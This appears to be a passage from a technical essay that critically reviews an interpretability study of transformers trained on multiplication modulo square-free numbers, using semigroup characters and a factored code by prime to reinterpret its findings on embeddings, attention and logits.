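Chen and colleagues propose that the network works in two phases. It finds the class J_d of the product ab, and then gives each candidate c in this class a score proportional to

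χ(a · b · c♯),

where χ is a character of the group J_d. Among units this is the GCR rule, since c♯ is then the ordinary inverse. In the other classes the argument is the same with a different identity. The character has its highest value at the local identity, and abc♯ is the local identity exactly if c = ab.

In the earlier example, 4 · 3 = 12 modulo 15, the product is in J₃, where every element is a power of 3. The character used here is the cosine of an angle that grows by a quarter turn each time the exponent rises by 1. It equals 1 at 6, 0 at 3, −1 at 9 and 0 at 12.

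| Candidate c | Local inverse c♯ | 12 · c♯ modulo 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **12** | **3** | **6** | **1** |

With half a turn per exponent instead, 6 and 9 would both have the value 1, and the candidate 3 would tie with 12. Chen and colleagues show that a network can avoid such ties without using every character of a class, provided that only the local identity has the top value for every character the network uses.

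The rule compares candidates only within the right class, and it would fail badly without the first phase, called *routing*. Zero is its own local identity and local inverse, and a · b · 0 is 0 for every a and b, so 0 would pass its own class's test perfectly for every question. Other wrong candidates would also pass. For example, for 1 · 2 = 2, the candidate 12 has the local inverse 3, and 2 · 3 = 6 is the local identity of J₃. The unembedding gives all candidates a logit at once, so the network needs some way to keep the logits of candidates from other classes below that of the right answer.

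### Characters defined on every input

Chen and colleagues argue that the network can't run the same inverse lookup on all inputs, because some inputs have no inverse. This is true of the lookup, but a character doesn't require inverses. A character of a monoid is a function χ that assigns each element a complex number, is not zero everywhere, and satisfies χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). In a group, χ(a) is never 0, because χ(a)χ(a⁻¹) must equal χ(1), which is 1, but in a monoid χ can be 0 on elements without inverses.

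In *The multiplicative semigroup of integers modulo m*, Hewitt and Zuckerman (1960) worked out all the characters for every modulus, which they called *semicharacters*. They start with a class that has a local identity e, take a character of its group, and extend it to every number x. The value at x is the character's value at xe if xe is in the class, and 0 otherwise. For n = 6, the class J₂ = {2, 4} has the local identity 4 and a character with the value −1 at 2 and 1 at 4. The extended character is −1 at 5, because 5 · 4 is 2 modulo 6, and 0 at 3, because 3 · 4 is 0 modulo 6, which is outside the class.

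A finite commutative group has as many characters as elements, so each class supplies as many as it has elements. For a square-free n, the total is exactly n. These are the six characters for n = 6, with the numbers in order of their classes:

| Source class | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Factor for 2 | Factor for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | trivial | trivial |
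| J₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | trivial | sign |
| J₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | constant | trivial |
| J₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | constant | sign |
| J₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | trivial | constant |
| J₆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant | constant |

The last two columns follow *Semi-Characters of the Multiplicative Semigroup of Integers Modulo m* (Parízek and Schwarz, 1961), which builds the same characters one prime at a time. Each character is a product with one factor for each prime p that divides n. The factor is either the constant 1 or one of the p − 1 characters of the non-zero numbers modulo p, set to 0 at multiples of p. The *trivial* character is 1 at every number that p does not divide. The *sign* character for 3 is 1 at numbers with remainder 1 and −1 at numbers with remainder 2. Each prime p allows p choices, so there are again n characters in all.

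These characters are a special case of a theorem by Clifford, Munn and Ponizovskiĭ, of which *On the irreducible representations of a finite semigroup* gives a short proof. The irreducible representations of a finite semigroup come from its *maximal subgroups*, the largest groups inside it. For a square-free modulus, the maximal subgroups are the gcd classes. Chen and colleagues call the theorem the algebraic justification for their class-by-class rule. But these are representations of the whole semigroup. Each comes from one class and has a value for every input, as the fourth row of the table does. That row also has different values for 1 and 5, which are outside its source class. So the theorem is not evidence for several codes over one.

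### An exact test for the right answer

In a group, a weighted sum of characters can equal 1 when x = c and 0 otherwise. The same is possible in a monoid that has enough characters. Steinberg (2006), in *Möbius Functions and Semigroup Representation Theory II*, shows that the algebra of a finite inverse semigroup splits completely into pieces built from its maximal subgroups. If the semigroup is commutative, every function on its elements is therefore a weighted sum of characters. *Fourier inversion for finite inverse semigroups* (2012) gives general formulas for recovering a function in this way, and *Bochner's theorem for finite inverse semigroups and its connection to Choi's theorem* (2025) extends them to functions whose values are matrices.

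If the modulus n is square-free, two numbers are equal modulo n exactly when they are equal modulo every prime p that divides n. The test is therefore a product with one factor for each p.

If c is not 0 modulo p, the factor is

(1/(p − 1)) · Σ χ(x) · χ̄(c),

where the sum runs over the p − 1 characters of the non-zero numbers modulo p, each with the value 0 at multiples of p, and the bar stands for the complex conjugate. If x equals c modulo p, every term is 1, and so is the factor. If x is another non-zero number, the terms are evenly spread around a circle and add up to 0. If x is 0 modulo p, every term is 0.

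If c is 0 modulo p, the factor is

1 − χ₀(x),

where χ₀ is the trivial character for p. This is 1 if p divides x and 0 otherwise.

For 4 · 3 = 12 modulo 15, the candidate 12 is 0 modulo 3 and 2 modulo 5. Its factor for 3 is 1 − χ₀(12) = 1, and its factor for 5 is also 1 because 4 · 3 equals the candidate, so the two factors multiply to 1. The candidate 2 agrees with 12 modulo 5 but not modulo 3, where all the terms vanish, so it gets 0. The candidate 0 gets 1 for the prime 3 but 1 − 1 = 0 for the prime 5, so it no longer passes on every question.

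This test contains the local rule. For a candidate in J_d, the factors for the primes that do not divide d multiply to the average of χ(abc♯) over all the characters of J_d. The factors for the primes that divide d rule out products that are not multiples of d. For 1 · 2 = 2, for example, the candidate 12 satisfies the local rule but is ruled out because its factor for the prime 3 is 1 − χ₀(2) = 0. The arithmetic can be described equally well as routing followed by a local score or as a single formula in which each character stands for the same function of all n numbers. Only measurements on a trained network can therefore show whether the network has separate codes.

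The characters of a group are orthogonal, but those of a monoid need not be, and the subtraction corrects for this. In the table for n = 6, for example, the J₃ character and the constant character both equal 1 at three numbers, and taking their difference removes this overlap. The test for 0 modulo 165 is a product of three factors of the form 1 − χ₀, which expands into eight terms with plus and minus signs. This is an example of *Möbius inversion*, a generalisation of inclusion–exclusion that Steinberg uses to split the algebra.

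Because χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b), a network could compute the characters of a and b separately and then multiply them. Expanding the product over the primes turns each candidate's score into a sum of the characters of ab with fixed weights, which a single unembedding matrix can compute. The exact test needs 165 independent functions, so it doesn't fit in the 128-dimensional residual stream of the network that Chen and colleagues trained. The network can at most approximate the test, which is enough if the right answer still gets the highest logit.

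### Moduli that are not square-free

The picture of one group per class depends on a square-free modulus, and it already fails for n = 12. There are six gcd classes:

| Class | Elements | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 1, 5, 7, 11 | 1 |
| J₂ | 2, 10 | none |
| J₃ | 3, 9 | 9 |
| J₄ | 4, 8 | 4 |
| J₆ | 6 | none |
| J₁₂ | 0 | 0 |

Modulo 12, the squares of 2 and 10 are both 4, and 2 · 10 is 8, so the product of any two elements of J₂ lies outside J₂. In J₆, the square of 6 is 0. Neither class contains an idempotent, so neither has a local identity or local inverses. The proof for square-free moduli fails at its first step, because 2 and 12/2 = 6 share the prime factor 2. The lcm rule also fails, since lcm(2, 2) is 2 but the product of two elements of J₂ is in J₄. For a general modulus n, the product of an element of J_d and an element of J_e is in the class of gcd(de, n).

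*The multiplicative semigroup of a Dedekind domain* (2023) shows that the class of x is a group exactly when x and x² have the same multiples. Modulo 12, the multiples of 2 are all six even numbers, but the multiples of 4 are only 0, 4 and 8. No multiplication can therefore turn 4 back into 2, and the class of 2 is not a group. Hewitt and Zuckerman proved that a modulus with r different prime factors has 2ʳ idempotents. Every group contains an idempotent, and modulo 12 there are only four, so the six classes cannot all be groups.

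There are also too few characters. Their number is the product of 1 + pᵃ − pᵃ⁻¹ over the primes p that divide the modulus, where pᵃ is the highest power of p that divides it. For modulus 12, this gives 3 · 3 = 9 characters for 12 numbers. Parízek and Schwarz worked through the modulus 360, which has only 175 characters.

As a result, some pairs of numbers have equal values under every character. Modulo 12, 4 is its own square, so χ(4) is 0 or 1. Also, χ(8) = χ(2)χ(4). If χ(4) is 1, then χ(8) = χ(2). If χ(4) is 0, then χ(8) is 0, and χ(2) is also 0 because its square is χ(4). So no combination of characters can distinguish the answer 2 from the answer 8. The same holds for 10 and 4, and for 6 and 0.

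Matrices can still distinguish these numbers. One representation assigns the 2 × 2 identity matrix to every odd number, the zero matrix to every multiple of 4, and the matrix N, with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, to the remaining numbers 2, 6 and 10. These matrices multiply in the same way as the numbers, since N² is the zero matrix. The numbers 2 and 8 have different matrices but the same character, because a character is the trace of the matrix and both traces are 0. A network could use such a representation only if it read out something other than the character.

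Steinberg gives a decomposition for commutative semigroups that also covers elements like 6, which have a power equal to 0. Tools for these moduli therefore exist, but they go beyond groups and their characters. Chen and colleagues studied only square-free moduli, about 61% of positive integers, and left the rest to future work.

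## What was found inside transformers trained on composite multiplication

Chen and colleagues trained transformers on four square-free moduli: 113 (prime), 143 (11 · 13), 154 (2 · 7 · 11) and 165 (3 · 5 · 11). They presented the work at an interpretability workshop in July 2026. Most of their measurements come from modulus 165 and a single training run, seed 1.

The architecture and most training settings are those that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The transformer has four attention heads of 32 dimensions each. Training made 25,000 passes over 30% of the multiplication table, about 8,170 of the 27,225 pairs, and another 30% was used to monitor progress. The network was trained with strong weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and it grokked. Nanda's team had found no grokking in the addition task without weight decay.

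The hypothesis predicts a role for each layer. The embedding should give each gcd class its own subspace, and attention should move the product into the subspace of its class. The MLP should then multiply, and the unembedding should score the candidates in that class using local inverses. The evidence varies considerably in quality between layers.

### Waves within each class

A Fourier transform of the embedding, with the numbers in their usual order, shows some regular bands but no clear structure. Any network that represents divisibility should produce some bands, because multiples of 3, for example, recur every three numbers. To find better coordinates, Chen and colleagues split the embedding table into one block per class and reordered the rows of each block by their exponents.

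The members of J₃ are products of powers of 12 and 156, modulo 165. The exponent of 12 runs from 0 to 3 and that of 156 from 0 to 9, so the 40 members fill a 4 × 10 grid. The local identity, 111, is in the corner, and 57, which is 12 · 156, is one step away from it in each direction. Each of the 128 columns of the embedding assigns a value to every cell of the grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of these values measures the strength of each possible wave. One of the 40 waves is constant and only records the average of the class, which leaves 39.

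| Class | Key frequencies | All frequencies | Variance in the key frequencies | Share if all were equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 8 | 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| J₃ | 7 | 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
| J₅ | 5 | 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| J₁₁ | 4 | 7 | 99.1% | 57% |
| J₁₅ | 4 | 9 | 94.3% | 44% |

The last column is a simple division that roughly indicates how surprising each row is. The concentration is striking for J₁ but less so for J₁₁, where the strongest four of seven frequencies would hold more than half of the variance even if it were spread evenly. The team left out J₃₃, J₅₅ and J₁₆₅ as too small for the comparison to mean much (J₅₅ has only one frequency that isn't constant). The paper states no cut-off for calling a frequency "key". Choosing the strongest frequencies after looking at the spectrum always inflates the result a little, but it can't raise the share from 10% to 97%.

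The embedding contains waves in the exponents, both for units and for numbers without inverses. The reordering that reveals them comes from the arithmetic rather than from the network, as with the discrete logarithms that Nguyen used for prime moduli, so there was little room to choose an ordering because it looked good.

Chen and colleagues then take the waves as support for the view that the network itself partitions the numbers by class. This is harder to accept, because the researchers partitioned the numbers themselves before they looked for waves. If a single set of waves ran through several classes, a separate Fourier transform for each class would still find it in all of them. They also report that larger classes reuse the frequencies of smaller ones, which fits a shared code at least as well as regional ones.

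### How many dimensions the classes take up

The team also used principal component analysis (PCA) to measure how many directions the vectors of each class vary in. In every class, fewer than 20% of the components accounted for 95% of the variance. A small class has few vectors and so can't vary in many directions, so the team also tested random sets of numbers of the same sizes. These needed substantially more components. They concluded that the network compresses each class into a "tight, localized" subspace.

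The control rules out class size as the explanation, but the factored toy code for the numbers 0 to 7 would also pass it. In that code the four even numbers vary only along v, while nearly any random four numbers include both even and odd ones, so they also vary along u. A random set needs more dimensions than a class does whenever the code records class membership somewhere, as both factored and regional codes do.

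The team also counted, across ten seeds, how many components are needed to capture 95% of the variance of the *whole* embedding. This measurement bears more directly on whether the classes have their own subspaces.

| Modulus | Number of gcd classes | Mean components | Range over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2 | 9.6 | 7–13 |
| 143 | 4 | 10.9 | 8–14 |
| 154 | 8 | 10.1 | 9–12 |
| 165 | 8 | 10.0 | 9–11 |

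At roughly one dimension per key frequency, J₁ and J₃ would take up about 15 dimensions between them if their subspaces were perpendicular, and they contain only 120 of the 165 numbers. All eight classes together fit into about 10. **So the classes can't occupy separate subspaces, and most of the directions that one class uses must also serve others.**

The row for 113 makes the same point in another way. Under a prime modulus there is one class of 112 numbers, plus 0 by itself, and the embedding still needs nearly ten dimensions. Going from that to eight classes adds almost nothing. (The figure for 113 also agrees with Nguyen's separate analysis. The four frequencies found there take seven dimensions, two for each full wave and one for the wave that only alternates between +1 and −1.)

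Overlap rules out a separate compartment for each class, but it doesn't settle whether the code is global. Classes could share a subspace and still use it differently, as in the reversed toy code, where the same direction meant size for even numbers and 3 minus size for odd ones. The remaining claim is about how the meaning of shared directions changes between classes. In three-dimensional plots, which Chen and colleagues offer only as illustration, the classes form clusters arranged in rings.

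### Blocks in the attention weights

Routing would make the mechanism regional in a strong sense, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to the attention heads. They plotted the weight that each head gives to the number a for all pairs of inputs, with both inputs sorted by class and then by exponent. In head 0, the weights form rectangular blocks whose edges fall on the borders between classes. Heads 1 to 3 have finer checkerboard patterns, which suggests that their weights also depend on the exponents within a class. Chen and colleagues interpret head 0 as a "macroscopic router" that identifies the class of the output, while the other heads carry the details.

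Runs with other seeds and all four moduli gave similar blocks, although the team looked at only one head in each run. The blocks are hardly informative for modulus 113, where the only border separates 0 from everything else.

To see what a block pattern can mean, one has to look at how a head arrives at its weights. The head compares a *query*, computed from the vector at the equals sign, with a *key* computed from the vector at each position. The equals sign is the same token for every question, so the query never changes. This leaves one score for a, which doesn't depend on b, and one score for b, which doesn't depend on a. The attention that the equals sign pays to itself is negligible, according to the paper. If the scores are s(a) and t(b), the weight on a is therefore

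weight on a = 1 / (1 + e^(t(b) − s(a))),

and the weight on b is the remainder. The two functions s and t can differ if the network also has a learned vector for each position, as the addition network did.

Suppose a head gives every multiple of 3 a score of 2 and every other number 0. Its weights on a would be as follows.

| | b is not a multiple of 3 | b is a multiple of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a is not a multiple of 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
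| a is a multiple of 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

This head's weights don't indicate whether the product is a multiple of 3, even though a plot of them would have perfectly clean blocks. The weight is 0.50 both in the only cell where the product isn't a multiple of 3 and in one of the three cells where it is. The other two cells have weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

No other choice of scores avoids this. Suppose the weight on a depended only on the class of ab. Take any a and b from J₃ and any unit u. Both ab and ub belong to J₃, so the pairs (a, b) and (u, b) would need the same weight. That requires s(a) − t(b) = s(u) − t(b), and so s(a) = s(u). The same argument applies to every other class and to t, so s and t would each be constant and the weights wouldn't vary. An attention weight in this network that varies with the input therefore can't depend only on the product's class. The blocks in head 0 reflect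 the classes of the two inputs, which the embedding already contains.

The comparison with addition suggests further caution about inferring a head's role from its attention pattern. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of plot and found attention weights that rose and fell with a and b at one of the key frequencies. Closer examination showed that two of the four heads computed approximate products of sines and cosines at a particular frequency, while the other two mainly enlarged the input vectors in the residual stream. A head whose attention varies with the class of its inputs could also be adjusting vector sizes, and the plot for head 0 does not rule this out.

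### One output matrix for every product

Let M be the fixed matrix by which a head multiplies the vectors it attends to (W_OV in the paper). If x_a and x_b are the embeddings of the two inputs, the head adds

(weight on a) · M·x_a + (weight on b) · M·x_b

to the stream at the equals sign. Because each head works in 32 dimensions, M can have at most 32 singular values, the numbers that measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions. Chen and colleagues found that in head 0 just 4 of them account for 95% of the variance in the weights, and 8 for more than 99.9%.

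M is the same for every question, so it can't project the inputs into the subspace of whichever class the output belongs to, as they describe. The product belongs to J₁₅ in 3 · 5 and to J₃₃ in 3 · 11, but M·x₃ is the same vector both times. The head can lengthen or shorten its contribution but can't turn it towards a different subspace. Since M has only about eight directions of any strength, head 0 writes into the same eight or so dimensions whatever the inputs are.

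The team then compared these dimensions with those of each class's embeddings using *principal angles*. This method finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The cosine of the angle between a pair is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For every class of reasonable size, the first few cosines were at least 0.8, and the next was much lower. The drop came after 8 directions for J₁ and 7 for J₃, matching each class's number of key frequencies.

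Chen and colleagues take this match as strong evidence that head 0 filters out what doesn't belong to the target class. There is a simpler reading. If the vectors of J₃ vary in seven directions, M has no important eighth direction to match, so the cosines must fall after the seventh for any subspace that contains those seven. The result would then mean that the subspace of head 0 roughly contains the subspaces of all the classes. Chen and colleagues also infer from it that the subspaces of smaller classes must overlap with those of larger ones. This overlap agrees with the count of ten dimensions for the whole embedding, and it makes M look like a common channel rather than a router. The paper reports no such comparison for heads 1 to 3, so it isn't known whether head 0 is special in this respect.

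### A class can be found without routing by attention

The network must settle the class of the product somehow, or it would give answers from the wrong class. The MLP could do this by itself with very little effort. Let z₃ be 1 for multiples of 3 and 0 for other numbers, and suppose that the embedding stores z₃ along some direction. If the heads simply pass on both inputs with equal weight, the stream contains the sum z₃(a) + z₃(b). One neuron can then compute

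ReLU(1 − z₃(a) − z₃(b)),

which is 1 if 3 divides neither number and 0 if it divides at least one of them. Since 3 is prime, it divides the product exactly in the second case. Two more neurons of this kind, for 5 and 11, complete the job. For 12 · 10 the three neurons give 0, 0 and 1, so 3 and 5 divide the product and 11 doesn't, which puts it in J₁₅. Indeed, the product is 120.

This construction was built by hand, and the trained network may work differently. Chen and colleagues also trained a network without attention. It joins the vectors of a and b end to end into one vector of 256 numbers, then passes this through an MLP with 512 neurons and an unembedding. It generalised faster than the transformer and eventually performed equally well. They suggest that an MLP given both vectors side by side can do both the routing and the multiplication.

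That is plausible, and it shows that the task doesn't require class-dependent attention. But the transformer may still use its attention blocks, since two architectures can solve the same task in different ways. One could test this by fixing the weights of head 0 at one half for every pair and checking whether the network starts to make mistakes, particularly by choosing answers from the wrong class. The paper doesn't include such an experiment.

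### Neurons

If attention can't determine the class of the product, the MLP has to do it, and the MLP is the part of the network the team examined least. They plotted the activity of individual neurons over all pairs of inputs, sorted as before. The plots again show blocks with edges at the class borders and periodic textures inside. For the stability checks, the team picked three neurons at random for each setting. The exact patterns differed between seeds, but the blocks persisted.

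These plots show that the neurons are sensitive to class and to exponent, as expected, since their inputs carry both. It would be more informative to know whether any of them respond to the class of the product rather than the classes of a and b, and the plots could in principle show this. With eight classes for each input, there are 64 blocks. Nine of them contain the pairs whose product is in J₁₅, among them J₃ × J₅, J₁ × J₁₅ and J₁₅ × J₁₅. A neuron that detects this class should be active in all nine and quiet in the other 55. Chen and colleagues don't report whether such neurons exist.

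The team also doesn't count the neurons that follow a single frequency, as Nanda's team did for addition and Nguyen for multiplication modulo 113. For modulus 165, such a count would help show whether a neuron follows one wave across all the classes or different waves in different classes. The team leaves a full account of how the neurons perform multiplication to future work.

### How well the local rule predicts the logits

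The best quantitative evidence concerns the end of the computation. Chen and colleagues used only the key frequencies to calculate the scores χ(a · b · c♯) that the local rule gives to candidates in the product's class. They then fitted these scores to the real logits with a separate linear regression for each class. The table shows the share of the variance in the centred logits that the fit explains.

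| Class of the product | Candidates in the class | Classes of the inputs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₅₅ | 2 | J₅ × J₁₁ | 99.4% |
| J₃₃ | 4 | J₃ × J₁₁ | 80.2% |
| J₁₅ | 10 | J₃ × J₅ | 95.2% |
| J₁₁ | 8 | J₁ × J₁₁ | 86.8% |
| J₅ | 20 | J₁ × J₅ | 86.9% |
| J₃ | 40 | J₁ × J₃ | 76.5% |
| J₁ | 80 | J₁ × J₁ | 71.2% |

The top row carries the least information, although it looks the most impressive. J₅₅ contains only 55 and 110, and its one non-constant character is +1 for the right candidate and −1 for the wrong one. The fit therefore succeeds whenever the right candidate leads the other by a steady margin, however the model produces that margin.

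The bottom row has the lowest figure but is better evidence. There are 6,400 pairs of units and 80 candidates for each, so the regression has to account for 512,000 logits with only a handful of adjustable weights. That it explains 71.2% of their variance is unlikely to be chance. But J₁ is an ordinary group, where local inverses are just inverses, so this row supports the older recipe for groups and not its extension. The evidence for the extension comes from the rows in between, such as J₃ with 76.5% and J₅ with 86.9%, where the characters clearly explain much of the variance too.

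Between an eighth and a quarter of the variance in those two classes remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues note that the fit is worse for larger classes and suggest that distorted waves or corrections for particular classes may account for the remaining variance. But class size can't fully explain the worse fit, because J₃₃ has four candidates and fits worse than J₁₅, which has ten.

It is also not quite clear which questions the fits cover. According to the text, they include every pair whose product falls in the class, but the table lists a single combination of input classes for each fit. The difference is large for J₁₅, where 4,500 pairs have their product in the class and only 800 of them consist of a number from J₃ followed by one from J₅.

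For addition, Nanda and colleagues had gone further. Their fit covered all 113 candidates for every pair and explained 95% of the variance. When they replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, the network's loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also looked for the waves in the weights, and found that the combined matrix from neurons to logits differed by less than 0.55% from one made up only of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies. For multiplication, the hypothesis says that the unembedding stores the characters of the local inverses. The multiplication paper infers their presence from the logits alone, and the corresponding check would be to look for them in the unembedding itself.

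### Candidates outside the right class

The most serious gap is that, for each question, the regression predicts scores only for candidates in the class of the right answer. For 12 · 10 = 120, these are the ten multiples of 15 from 15 to 150, and the fit ignores the other 155 logits. For a product in J₅₅, it ignores 163 of the 165.

But the choice between classes is the part of the hypothesis that needs support. Since 0 passes the local test on every question, something in the network has to keep its logit low when the product isn't 0, and do the same for all other candidates from wrong classes. The regression can't show what does this or how well it works. The network's correct answers aren't evidence for the hypothesis either, since any method that answers correctly ranks the right class highest.

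The single formula built from characters defined on all 165 numbers also contains the local rule, so it makes the same prediction within a class. Both accounts therefore predict a good fit in this table. Because the team fitted each class separately, each class could also have its own weights for the waves, so the fits don't test whether one set of weights would work for all classes. Predicting all 165 logits for every pair with one model would be a much harder test, and would also test the choice of class.

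### Correlations and interventions

The main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their "evidence is only correlational". They plan to follow it up with *ablations*, which remove part of a network's activity, and *activation patching*, which replaces part of it with activity from another input. Yet their summary of the mechanism says that the network projects the product into the appropriate subspace and applies a local inverse there, as if both steps were established. The measurements support the narrower claim that the embeddings contain waves in the exponents of each class, that attention and neurons respond to the classes of the inputs, and that characters predict much of the difference between logits within a class.

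Some of these findings were checked across more training runs than others. The team counted embedding dimensions in ten seeds for each modulus. It shows Fourier spectra, attention maps and neurons for a selection of seeds, in which the strongest frequencies change from run to run but the division into blocks persists. The logit fits come from the main run at modulus 165. The team suspects that the network acquires its structure during grokking, building larger classes from smaller ones learned earlier, but hasn't yet tracked this during training.

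The results cover only square-free moduli, and the researchers didn't study larger models. They point out that joining sequences of text is also an operation without inverses, but warn against treating the multiplication network as a direct model of language.

No follow-up with the planned interventions seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but Zheng, Li and colleagues ran experiments of this type on related tasks in *From Groups to Rings*. They studied transformers that had grokked 11 small commutative algebras, which are number systems built from remainders modulo 2, 3, 5 or 7. The Wedderburn–Artin theorem describes how such systems split into independent components. To test whether the networks compute along these components, the team used *interchange interventions*. They copied the activity thought to encode one component from one question into another and checked whether the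 answer changed as the algebra predicts. It did so at least 97% of the time in every grokked network. The networks' errors tended to stay within one component.

Six of the 11 algebras contain non-zero elements with a power equal to 0, like 6 modulo 12, so the method can handle a complication that the multiplication paper left out. The integers modulo 165 are not among these algebras, so the result does not automatically apply to them. However, the components that Zheng and colleagues tested are more like the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, which every number has, than like gcd classes, since each number belongs to only one class.

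## Whether one code with a part for each prime explains the same findings

Chen and colleagues began their measurements on the multiplication network by sorting the numbers into gcd classes. But a number modulo 165 also has three remainders, modulo 3, 5 and 11, and multiplication handles each of them separately. For example, the remainder of ab modulo 3 depends only on the remainders of a and b modulo 3. A network could therefore learn a small code for each prime and add the three together. In this factored code, every direction would keep its meaning for all 165 numbers, yet the code would produce nearly all the patterns that Chen and colleagues found in the embedding.

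### Two small codes for the numbers modulo 15

By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders modulo 3 and 5 determine it modulo 15. The theorem breaks a computation into smaller, independent ones, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes for addition. The table places each number by its two remainders. The first column is for 0, and the rest follow the powers of 2 modulo 5, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

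| | 0 mod 5 | 1 mod 5 | 2 mod 5 | 4 mod 5 | 3 mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mod 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 mod 3 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 mod 3 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The gcd classes are blocks of this table. The number 0 is in the corner, J₃ is the rest of the top row, J₅ is the rest of the first column, and J₁ is the remaining block of eight.

To turn the numbers into vectors, let s, g, h, z₃ and z₅ be unit vectors at right angles to each other, and give each remainder a vector:

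- modulo 3: 1 is s, 2 is −s, and 0 is z₃
- modulo 5: 1 is g, 2 is h, 4 is −g, 3 is −h, and 0 is z₅

A number's vector is the sum of its two parts. For example, 12 has remainder 0 modulo 3 and remainder 2 modulo 5, so its vector is z₃ + h, and the vector of 7 is s + h. The four non-zero remainders modulo 5 are a quarter turn apart on a circle, and zero has a separate point off the circle.

A network can multiply in this code without finding the gcd class first. A number's coordinate along s is 0 for multiples of 3 and 1 or −1 otherwise, and the coordinate of ab is the product of the coordinates of a and b. The four ReLU neurons that multiplied the signs of two permutations can also multiply these coordinates, including for multiples of 3. With coordinates of 0 and 1, for example, their outputs add up to 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The trigonometric identities from modular addition also combine two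 points on the circle correctly. If either number is a multiple of 5, both of its circle coordinates are 0, and so are the product's. One more neuron per prime can detect whether the product is a multiple of that prime, as described earlier.

The network can score a candidate c by taking the dot product of c's vector and the vector of the product. Each prime contributes 1 if the remainders agree and 0 or −1 if they don't, so the right answer scores 2 and no other candidate scores more than 1. For 8 · 12, which is 6 modulo 15, the vector of the product is z₃ + g. The candidate 6 scores 2. The candidates 0 and 1 each score 1, because 0 agrees with 6 only modulo 3 and 1 agrees with 6 only modulo 5.

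This rule never uses an inverse, because the unembedding stores the vector of c itself, which exists for every candidate. A network can therefore run the same dot-product lookup on all inputs, although Chen and colleagues concluded from the missing inverses that it can't. The exact test built from monoid characters takes 165 independent functions for modulus 165. This rule needs at most 2 + 4 + 10 = 16 dimensions, because it adds the scores for the primes instead of multiplying them.

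### What the class-by-class measurements would show

In the code for 15, the vectors of J₁ average to zero because opposite points cancel. The averages of J₃ and J₅ are z₃ and z₅, and the vector of 0 is z₃ + z₅. A plot coloured by class would therefore show clusters centred on the corners of a square. With larger primes, the code contains several independent circles, which together form a torus, the shape that Chen and colleagues report in their plots.

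A separate Fourier transform for each class would find the same waves repeatedly. J₃ goes around the circle once, and J₁ goes around it twice, once at s and once at −s, so the quarter-turn wave appears in both classes. J₁ and J₅ also share the half-turn wave along s. The larger class seems to reuse the waves of the smaller ones, although the code contains only one circle and one sign. For the same reason, the plane in which J₃ varies is part of the space in which J₁ varies, so the subspaces overlap.

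The classes would also look compressed, because J₁ varies in three dimensions, J₃ in two and J₅ in one, while the whole code has five. Random sets of the same size would usually vary in more dimensions, as in the factored toy code for 0 to 7.

The blocks in the attention weights and neurons can also be explained without regions. A weighted sum of a number's coordinates jumps at the class borders if it includes z₃ or z₅, and has a finer periodic pattern if it includes the waves.

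### Counting the key frequencies

The published tables allow a more precise comparison. The arithmetic below uses Chen and colleagues' numbers but doesn't appear in their paper.

They list 39 frequencies for the 40 members of J₃, which means they count each frequency and its mirror image separately. A wave's cosine and sine therefore count as two, and the number of key frequencies equals the number of dimensions they fill.

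For modulus 165, the non-zero remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 form groups with 2, 4 and 10 elements, which have 1, 3 and 9 frequencies apart from the constant one. Suppose the network uses 1, 3 and 4 of these, respectively. A class varies only in the codes for the primes that don't divide its members, so its number of key frequencies should be the sum of the numbers used for those primes.

| Class | Codes that vary | Predicted key frequencies | Reported |
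|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 3, 5 and 11 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| J₃ | 5 and 11 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 |
| J₅ | 3 and 11 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| J₁₁ | 3 and 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| J₁₅ | 11 | 4 | 4 |

All five counts agree, but only two are real tests, because the values 1, 3 and 4 come from the same table and three rows are enough to fix them. The evidence is slightly stronger than this suggests, since 1 and 3 are also the largest possible values. Chen and colleagues left J₅₅ and J₃₃ out of their table on the grounds that all frequencies matter about equally in such small groups. If so, 1 and 3 follow from that, and only the 4 is fitted. A class with its own code could have had quite a different number of key frequencies, up to 79 for J₁.

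A factored code also restricts *which* frequencies are active. A wave on J₁ has three frequencies, one for each prime. A sum of three separate codes contains only waves that vary with a single prime, and just 13 of the 79 are of this kind. Chen and colleagues show the active frequencies in plots but don't list them, so the counts alone can't rule out waves that mix primes. They do state that in one column of the embedding, J₃ and J₅ have exactly the same frequencies along the axis for the group with 10 elements.

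The team set up the axes so that each step along an axis multiplies by a fixed element of the class. Along the axis with 10 steps, this element is 46 for J₁, 156 for J₃, 145 for J₅ and 90 for J₁₅. All four have remainder 2 modulo 11, and their remainders modulo 3 and 5 are 0 or 1. A step along this axis therefore doubles the remainder modulo 11 and changes nothing else, whatever the class. The other axes work the same way for 3 and 5, so the class-by-class coordinates are the same as the prime-by-prime coordinates.

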